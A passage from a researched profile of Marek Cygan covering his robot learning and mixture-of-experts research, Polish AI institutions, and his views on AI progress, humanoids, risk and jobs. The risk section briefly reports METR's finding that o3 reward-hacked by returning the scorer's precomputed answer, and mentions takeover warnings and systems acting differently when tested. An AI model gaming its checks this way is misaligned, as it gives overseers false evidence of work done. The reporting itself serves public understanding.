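That month, the *Nomagic Employee Directory* from LeadIQ, which sells business contact data, listed a co-founder with the initials "M. C." as chief AI officer. This is presumably Cygan, and a change of title would fit the arrival of a chief scientist. But the directory isn't reliable enough to confirm the change, since it lists d'Orgeval as chief product officer, whereas Kahn calls him chief strategy officer three months later.

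### Teaching robots with fewer attempts

Cygan's name came near the front on his algorithms papers because theorists usually list authors alphabetically. On papers from his robot learning group at the university, it now tends to come last. In machine learning, the first author has normally done most of the work, and the last is often a senior researcher.

*Grasping Student* (2023), by Piotr Krzywicki, Krzysztof Ciebiera and colleagues, addresses the shortage of data on robot grasps. A robot learns which grasps work by trying them, and each attempt takes time on an expensive machine, while photographs of products are cheap. The group's system learned from a small set of real attempts and many photographs of products the robot had never handled. This approach is called semi-supervised learning, because only some of the training examples come with the right answer. When real attempts were scarce,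 the system did as well as an ordinary one trained on ten times as many. The group tested it in simulation and on a real robot. The method matters less to a company that records millions of picks a month, but it would still help with a new gripper or a new kind of product that has no records yet.

Michał Nauman led the group's work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for the outcomes of its actions. Many of these programs have two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates let the actor improve without seeing how every attempt ends. Researchers in robot control had mostly kept the critic small because bigger ones tended to make training unstable.

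*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024), by Nauman, Mateusz Ostaszewski, Krzysztof Jankowski, Piotr Miłoś and Cygan, showed that a much larger critic works well if the training keeps it stable. Their critic has about five million parameters, which is several times the usual size but tiny next to a language model. The training method keeps the signals inside the network on a steady scale and penalises large weights. It also resets the network from time to time but keeps the recorded experience, so the network can learn from it again. The program explores "optimistically" by favouring actions that might turn out better than it currently estimates.

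The method beat the leading alternatives across 40 simulated tasks from three standard collections. The hardest were the Dog and Humanoid tasks, in which a simulated body with many joints has to learn to stand, walk and run. The method was the first to come close to the best possible performance on them without also learning to predict how its surroundings would respond.

Each of those tasks needed its own network. Nauman and Cygan then worked with Carmelo Sferrazza, Aviral Kumar and Pieter Abbeel on *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, which csauthors.net, another bibliography, dates to May 2025. It trains one large critic on many tasks at once. This usually works poorly, partly because tasks with large rewards produce large errors, which dominate the training. The new critic divides the range of possible future rewards into intervals and gives each a probability, instead of predicting a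 single number, so the training error depends much less on the size of the rewards. The critic also learns a short numerical code for each task, which identifies the task it is working on.

The team tested this on more than 280 tasks from seven collections, including humanoid control and tasks in which the program receives only images. The shared critic achieved the best results to date, both on single tasks and on many together, and it learned new tasks from less experience. These were simulations, where a fall breaks nothing and the program can restart at once, whereas a warehouse robot can be damaged and takes time to reset.

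### Scaling laws for mixtures of experts

The group's most general results concern language models. In a standard model, every token (a word or piece of a word) passes through the whole network. In a mixture of experts (MoE), some layers consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters without more computation per token.

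Designers had usually made each expert as large as the layer it replaced. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), led by Jan Ludziejewski and Jakub Krajewski, examined whether that was the right size. It defined granularity $G$ as the size of the replaced layer divided by the size of one expert. If a layer has 64 full-sized experts and each token goes to one of them, then at $G = 8$ the same parameters make 512 smaller experts and each token goes to eight. The experts do the same amount of calculation, but the router can choose from about $10^{17}$ combinations instead of 64.

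From a large set of training runs they fitted a formula for the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

$$L(N, D, G) = c + \left(\frac{g}{G^{\gamma}} + a\right)\frac{1}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. Raising the granularity $G$ shrinks only the term $g/G^{\gamma}$, so each further split of the experts helps less than the one before. The router's computation grows with the number of experts, and beyond some point this increase outweighs the benefit of splitting them further. The best granularity is therefore finite, but it is above 1 at almost any compute budget, so the usual full-sized experts were too big.

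The paper also contradicted a 2022 prediction by Aidan Clark and colleagues that the advantage of MoE models would disappear as models grew. Clark's group had trained all its models on the same amount of text, which holds back the larger ones. When the amount of text grows with the model, the advantage widens. By the new formula, an MoE model trained with $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations matches a standard model trained with 20 times as many, and above $10^{25}$ operations the factor exceeds 40. The second figure is an extrapolation far beyond the scale of the paper's experiments.

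*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), again led by Ludziejewski, with Maciej Pióro and Krajewski, tested the common objection that MoE models waste memory because the computer must store every expert even though each token uses only a few. It drew on more than 280 training runs, with models of up to five billion parameters, and compared MoE and standard models with the same total number of parameters and therefore the same memory needs for storing them. The MoE model does less calculation per token, so it can train on more text with the same total computation. The paper's rule of thumb is that an MoE model with up to eight experts beats a standard model of the same total size if the amount of training text is multiplied by the number of experts. The advantage therefore depends on having that much more text, which is a limit in languages or subjects where good text is scarce.

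### The "Robot generalist" grant

Cygan's grant from Poland's National Science Centre (NCN), number 2024/54/E/ST6/00388, funds work that combines reinforcement learning with vision-language-action (VLA) models. The aims in NCN's *Robot generalist* are for robots to move roughly as fast and as smoothly as people, to notice and immediately correct mistakes such as dropping an object, and to find their own way around buildings. Its examples include fetching medicine in a hospital and helping elderly people cook and dress.

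One of the group's 2025 papers, *FlySearch*, shows that the third aim was still far from met. Adam Pardyl and colleagues tested whether models that handle both images and text could steer a simulated drone towards objects outdoors. The best models of the time could not reliably do even the easiest searches, and they fell further behind people as the tasks got harder.

The grant's goal is one robot that can switch between jobs without new programming, while Nomagic wants to master single tasks first and then build up to a general system. Progress on speed and recovery from errors would help both, but Nomagic's robot arms stay in one place, so they have less to gain from better navigation.

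### IDEAS NCBR and its successor

Poland's National Centre for Research and Development, a state agency that funds applied research, set up IDEAS NCBR in 2021 as a company for AI research. Its first head was Piotr Sankowski, an algorithms researcher at the University of Warsaw who had been writing papers with Cygan since at least 2012.

In October 2024 Sankowski lost a competition for the post to Grzegorz Borowik. Many researchers protested, including some at IDEAS NCBR. They argued that Borowik had a much weaker record in AI research and that the best people would leave. Officials defended the competition as fair and said the company should earn more from commercial work and depend less on public money. Part of the disagreement was about what IDEAS NCBR was for. Its supporters judged it by its papers and grants, as they would a university department, but it was legally a company, and its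 owner could reasonably ask about revenue. The government later created the IDEAS Research Institute, a separate organisation mainly for research, with Sankowski as its director.

Cygan's clearest link to IDEAS NCBR is through his co-authors. Sankowski still headed IDEAS NCBR when he, Cygan and ten others released the first scaling-law paper in February 2024, and Sankowski also co-wrote the second a year later. Their collaboration doesn't show that Cygan held a post there or took a side in the dispute. dblp lists the University of Warsaw as his only affiliation, and NASK mentions the university and Nomagic but not IDEAS NCBR.

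## His views on AI, robots and Poland

Cygan's public views on AI appear mostly in a long interview with Maciej Kawecki, who runs the Polish YouTube technology channel This Is IT, and in an essay, *AI in Robotics is Moving Fast … But is GPT Growth Slowing Down?*, which Nomagic published on 19 March 2025. He does not seem to have given a longer interview on these subjects since.

The Kawecki interview took place after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and before mid-July 2025. It was probably early in that period, because Cygan said models would learn to process video later. TubeGraph, a website of machine-written video summaries, gives the substance of his answers but not his exact words. A second summary on TubeGraph places his remark about AI-written code at two different points in the video, so its "quotations" are not very reliable.

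### Progress after GPT-4

Cygan told Kawecki that the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had been large, but that he expected later gains to be smaller. He thought developers would work instead on making models cheaper, more common and small enough for phones. In a 2025 essay he supported this prediction by arguing that models like GPT-4 had probably learned from almost the entire internet, so little new text was left. He added that a model that distils its training data may be unable to tell a new insight from a mistake, because neither appears in the data.

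By the time he wrote the essay, he saw a way around the problem. "Reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek R1 had learned to try many solutions to a task, including ones nobody had written down. In programming, tests can identify the solutions that work, and training rewards the model for those. The tests supply information that the internet lacked. He named coding and theorem proving as the areas where this approach worked best.

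Programming contests are a good test of that claim, since the organisers already check each program against hidden test data. Cygan had told Kawecki that he was surprised, some years earlier, when AI could write useful code from a description of what a function should do, because he had expected that to take much longer. At the ICPC World Finals in Baku in September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems within the five hours. The best student team, from St Petersburg State University, solved eleven, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten. The AI systems ran outside the official ranking and had far more computing power than three students sharing one machine.

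People kept beating AI slightly longer in contests with no single right answer, where one working program can score higher than another. In July 2025 Przemysław Dębiak, who studied at Cygan's faculty, beat ten other finalists and OpenAI's program at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, according to the University of Warsaw. But a computer can score these programs too, so Cygan's argument implied that AI would catch up. That December an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a regular AtCoder contest of the same type, ahead of about 800 people.

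Theorem proving also kept improving, as the computer-checked refutations of ETH showed in October 2026. His forecast that progress would flatten was wrong, and the argument he made in 2025 has held up very well. He was right that models would get cheaper. Stanford's AI Index (2025) reported that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But models also became much more capable as prices fell.

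The essay also extended the argument to robots. A robot can try to pick up an object and receive a reward if it succeeds, much as a program receives one for passing its tests. Learning this way is slow. At 500 picks an hour, one robot needs 2,000 hours, or about 83 days without a break, to make a million attempts, and some of the failures damage goods. The check is also less reliable than a program's tests, because a robot can lift a box and still crush it. Simulation is faster and safer, and Wulfmeier, Nomagic's chief scientist, still uses it. But he told Kahn he doubted that simulation or human remote control could close the remaining gap to the reliability warehouses need at a reasonable cost.

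### Every item pickable, and no need for humanoids

In the same essay, Cygan expected that robots would "soon" be able to pick every item in a warehouse, and thought the necessary grippers and control software should be within reach "in the next few years". That would bring the industry closer to "lights out" warehouses, which run without people.

Nomagic says it can handle over 95% of item types, but in a warehouse with 100,000 products that could still leave up to 5,000, presumably the hardest ones. Wulfmeier compares the problem to self-driving cars, which arrived much later than many people expected because rare situations kept coming up. Jan Zizka, who heads the warehouse robot company Brightpick, thinks a mixture works best today, with robots doing most of the repetitive work and people handling exceptions and peaks in demand (Developments Today's *The lights-out warehouse remains more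 roadmap than reality*). His caution is more believable because he would profit from promising full automation.

d'Orgeval, Cygan's co-founder, made a more specific forecast in March 2025. He expected lights-out warehouses by 2030, first in fashion or pharmacy, where the goods are fairly uniform, and not at Amazon, which has millions of products in each building. Both men's forecasts still have time to come true.

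Neither Cygan nor d'Orgeval expects humanoid robots to do this work. Cygan argues that a company can design a future warehouse around dedicated arms, and that an arm with at most 10 joints is far easier to keep supplied with spare parts than a humanoid with at least 100. D'Orgeval, who called humanoids "cool (and borderline useless)", argues that copying the way people do a job is rarely the cheapest way to automate it. Conveyors and wheels move heavy goods better than legs do, and a robot doesn't need legs to pick up the goods once they have arrived.

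Cygan's figure of 100 joints is too high for at least one leading humanoid. Boston Dynamics says the version of Atlas it presented in January 2026 has 56. His point about maintenance still holds with the lower number. If each joint independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, an arm with 10 joints has about a 10% chance of at least one failure that month, and a humanoid with 56 has about a 43% chance. However, a manufacturer can use the same motor in many joints, so the number of different spare parts need not grow nearly as fast as the number of joints.

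The case for humanoids is strongest in existing buildings. Sankaet Pathak, who runs the humanoid maker Foundation, contrasts them with conventional systems that take 12 to 18 months to install. A robot with two legs and two arms can use the same aisles and reach the same shelves as a person, so a factory can automate one job at a time (Sacra's *Humanoids Replace One Job At A Time*). Deloitte's *The world of humanoids* adds that humanoids suit warehouses where the products keep changing and workers are scarce. Cygan's argument about design concerns future warehouses, so it doesn't rebut the case for using humanoids in the many that are already built.

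Humanoids have so far done little of the world's work. The research firm Omdia estimated in January 2026 that manufacturers had shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Amazon alone had more than a million robots of all kinds in 2025 (Sacra's *Rebuilding Fulfillment Around Automation*). The best-documented humanoid trial was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the American company Figure says its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. The rate depended partly on the speed of the production line, so it isn't directly comparable with Nomagic's 500 picks.

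Edwards (2026) reports in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* that BMW was satisfied enough to order the next model. Edwards thinks price, more than intelligence, now keeps humanoids out of most factories, which is close to Cygan's view. Automated Warehouse's *Humanoids in warehouses* expects humanoids to find a niche handling exceptions while specialised machines do most of the work. If so, they might one day help when a Nomagic arm gets stuck.

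Cygan has a commercial interest in this dispute, since his company, Nomagic, sells dedicated robot arms. In July 2026 it was still promoting d'Orgeval's case against humanoids, in *Radio France Internationale interview with Tristan d'Orgeval on humanoids*. Few of the other participants are neutral either. Pathak sells humanoids, and Fortune's *Specialized robots not humanoid robots will dominate robotics* was written by a man who runs a company that sells specialised robots. He asks whether you would rather have a humanoid or a dishwasher wash your dishes. Most people would choose the dishwasher, but it does only part of the job, since someone still has to clear the table.

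As an academic, Cygan is more interested in adaptable robots. The public summary of his grant from the National Science Centre describes a future robot that cleans up after dinner in a busy household, and another that handles several stages of production in a factory. This is consistent with the essay, because an adaptable robot doesn't need to look like a person. He expects robots to take over tasks gradually in hotels, restaurants and hospitals before 2030, and thinks many of them will have wheels or four legs.

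### Misuse, autonomy and weapons

In their interview, Kawecki and Cygan discussed Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and ends with the robots destroying humanity. Cygan said that the threat was real and that nobody should ignore it, but that he was more worried about people using technology against each other. He also said that AI excited him more than it frightened him.

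A good argument for his ranking is that people already have motives to harm each other, and a tool that makes them more capable is dangerous even if it does exactly what they ask. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations.

Some leading researchers now rate the danger from the machines themselves much higher. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also said there that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Forbes Australia reported both remarks that month in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures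 ring a three-year alarm bell*.

Christiano worries about the kind of training that Cygan's essay praises. If training rewards a model for a high score, the model may learn to get the score without doing the job. The research organisation METR documented this in June 2025 with OpenAI's o3 model. When METR asked it to write a faster program for a calculation, o3 instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already worked out. On one set of research tasks, it cheated in about 30% of its attempts. This cheating is far from a takeover and doesn't show how likely one is, but it does show that a checker can reward the wrong thing, a problem the essay leaves out.

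Cygan thinks the freedom a machine is given should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Developers can let a robot act alone if the worst it might do is knock over a glass, but they should be far more careful with a self-driving car. The severity of a mistake can matter more than its frequency. If a robot breaks a $5 glass once in a hundred attempts, its errors cost an average of five cents per attempt. A machine that causes $10 million of harm once in a million attempts costs an average of $10 per attempt, although it fails ten thousand times less often. Cygan would let a production-line machine run by itself once it does its job consistently, because it has few complicated decisions to make.

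The rule works well for accidents that engineers can foresee and measure, but less well if a system behaves better during tests than afterwards, or if thousands of robots running the same software all make the same mistake on the same day. Someone who shares Christiano's fears could accept Cygan's rule and still disagree with him about almost every powerful AI system, because they would expect the worst error to do far more harm.

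He was most cautious about weapons, citing both the moral stakes and the risk of a wrong decision. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, by contrast, has long argued that a robot that feels no fear or anger might obey the laws of war more reliably than a soldier. To do so, the robot would have to recognise civilians and surrendering fighters in confusing conditions, which is the kind of decision Cygan worried about.

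Cygan seems to have made no public statement on AI regulation or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. His author page at Nomagic lists only two posts, neither about these subjects.

### Warehouse jobs and high-wage countries

Cygan told Kawecki that warehouse work is loud and unpleasant, that people typically leave after several months, and that it would be good if future generations didn't have to do it. His estimate of several months is plausible. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Amazon's turnover among hourly workers in the United States was about 150% a year, which means an average stay of eight months if the workforce stays the same size.

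But high turnover doesn't prove that workers would be better off without the jobs. Many take the work because it is the best available, and an employer can also reduce turnover by paying more or slowing the pace. Partial automation can even make the remaining work worse. In 2020 the American newsroom Reveal found that, over four years, serious injuries had been over 50% more common at Amazon's warehouses with robots than at those without. Cygan's argument applies better to fully automated warehouses than to the partly automated ones that exist now.

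Studies of earlier industrial robots have found different effects on jobs. In the United States, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that one extra robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found no effect on total employment, because new service jobs made up for the losses in manufacturing. German factories mostly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young people. Amazon may also hire fewer people. In October 2025 The New York Times described internal documents in which the company hoped that robots would let it avoid hiring over 600,000 people in the United States by 2033. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans.

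In the essay, Cygan looked ten years ahead to a time when mass production would have made robots cheap. He expected high-wage countries to become more competitive in manufacturing and more goods to be made close to their buyers. If a product takes ten hours of labour, making it in a country where labour costs $5 an hour instead of $40 saves $350, which can cover a lot of shipping. If robots do the work at the same price in both countries, that saving disappears and it makes sense to produce near the customer.

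There is some evidence for this. Marius Faber (2020) found that the spread of robots in the United States reduced employment in the parts of Mexico that competed with them. But robots are also available to poorer countries, and China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Suppliers, energy and existing factories seem to matter at least as much as wages.

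The economist Jakub Growiec, of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, is much gloomier about who would benefit. In *Świat ery AGI* (Growiec, 2025), he considers a future in which AI can do most human work. He thinks "fully automated luxury communism" is possible, but that extreme inequality and "technological neocolonialism" are more likely. He has far more powerful systems in mind than warehouse robot arms, but his warning still applies to Cygan's forecast, because a country can become more competitive while most of the gains go to the robots' owners, who may live abroad.

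Poland's labour costs are about half the European Union's average, and companies such as Amazon run warehouses there that serve German customers. If Cygan is right, cheap robots will weaken one reason for putting those warehouses in Poland.

### Poland's talent and what it lacks

Cygan has been discussing Poland's prospects in AI since at least May 2018, when he sat on an Infoshare panel called "AI in Poland and Poles in AI". In the Kawecki interview he said that Poland had excellent young programmers, but that many left because the most advanced work needed a specialised environment that the country didn't always have. He had stayed for family and cultural reasons. He also said that Poland did poorly in European comparisons of innovation, although new technology companies were appearing.

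Poland's talent is easy to confirm at the very top. The University of Warsaw has won two world titles and the first European student championship, and it hosted the 2026 edition for 53 universities. The wider pool of AI specialists was less impressive. In a 2020 interview with Sztuczna Inteligencja, Sankowski, who later headed IDEAS NCBR, cited a 2019 report in which the Czech Republic had as many AI specialists as Poland, which has more than three times the population.

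Several of Warsaw's champions did leave. Tomasz Czajka, from the team that won in 2003, has worked at SpaceX in California since 2014. Filip Wolski, Cygan's team-mate in Tokyo, and Pachocki both went to OpenAI, and in 2017 Wolski co-wrote the paper that introduced PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. These famous cases are weak evidence about the average graduate, but they fit Cygan's explanation, since no Polish employer could have offered them comparable work at the time.

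The innovation figures also support him. The European Commission's 2025 scoreboard put Poland among the "emerging innovators", the lowest of its four groups. Poland spent about 1.6% of its national income on research and development in 2023, compared with about 2.2% for the European Union.

The government is trying to supply some of what is missing. One goal of its draft AI policy is to make Poland the "heart of the AI continent" by getting key industries to use the technology, according to the Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs. In Kraków, the academic supercomputing centre Cyfronet is building the Gaia AI Factory, which will combine computing power, data and skilled people (Cyfronet, 2026). Marek Magryś of Cyfronet says it will let researchers work on a scale that a single team could not reach before. This addresses the lack of a specialised environment but not the salary gap with California.

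Cygan's last complaint was that universities and companies in Poland need to work together more, with simpler formalities. The scoreboard can't be used to test this claim, because it measures spending and results, and a country can score badly on both for reasons unrelated to paperwork. His own arrangement shows that cooperation is possible under the present rules. Nomagic sponsors the robot learning lab he leads at the university, Nowicki said in Hoxton Ventures' *Founder Spotlight*, and it also offers internships through its university programme. But Cygan works on both sides of that partnership, an advantage most Polish professors looking for an industrial partner don't have.
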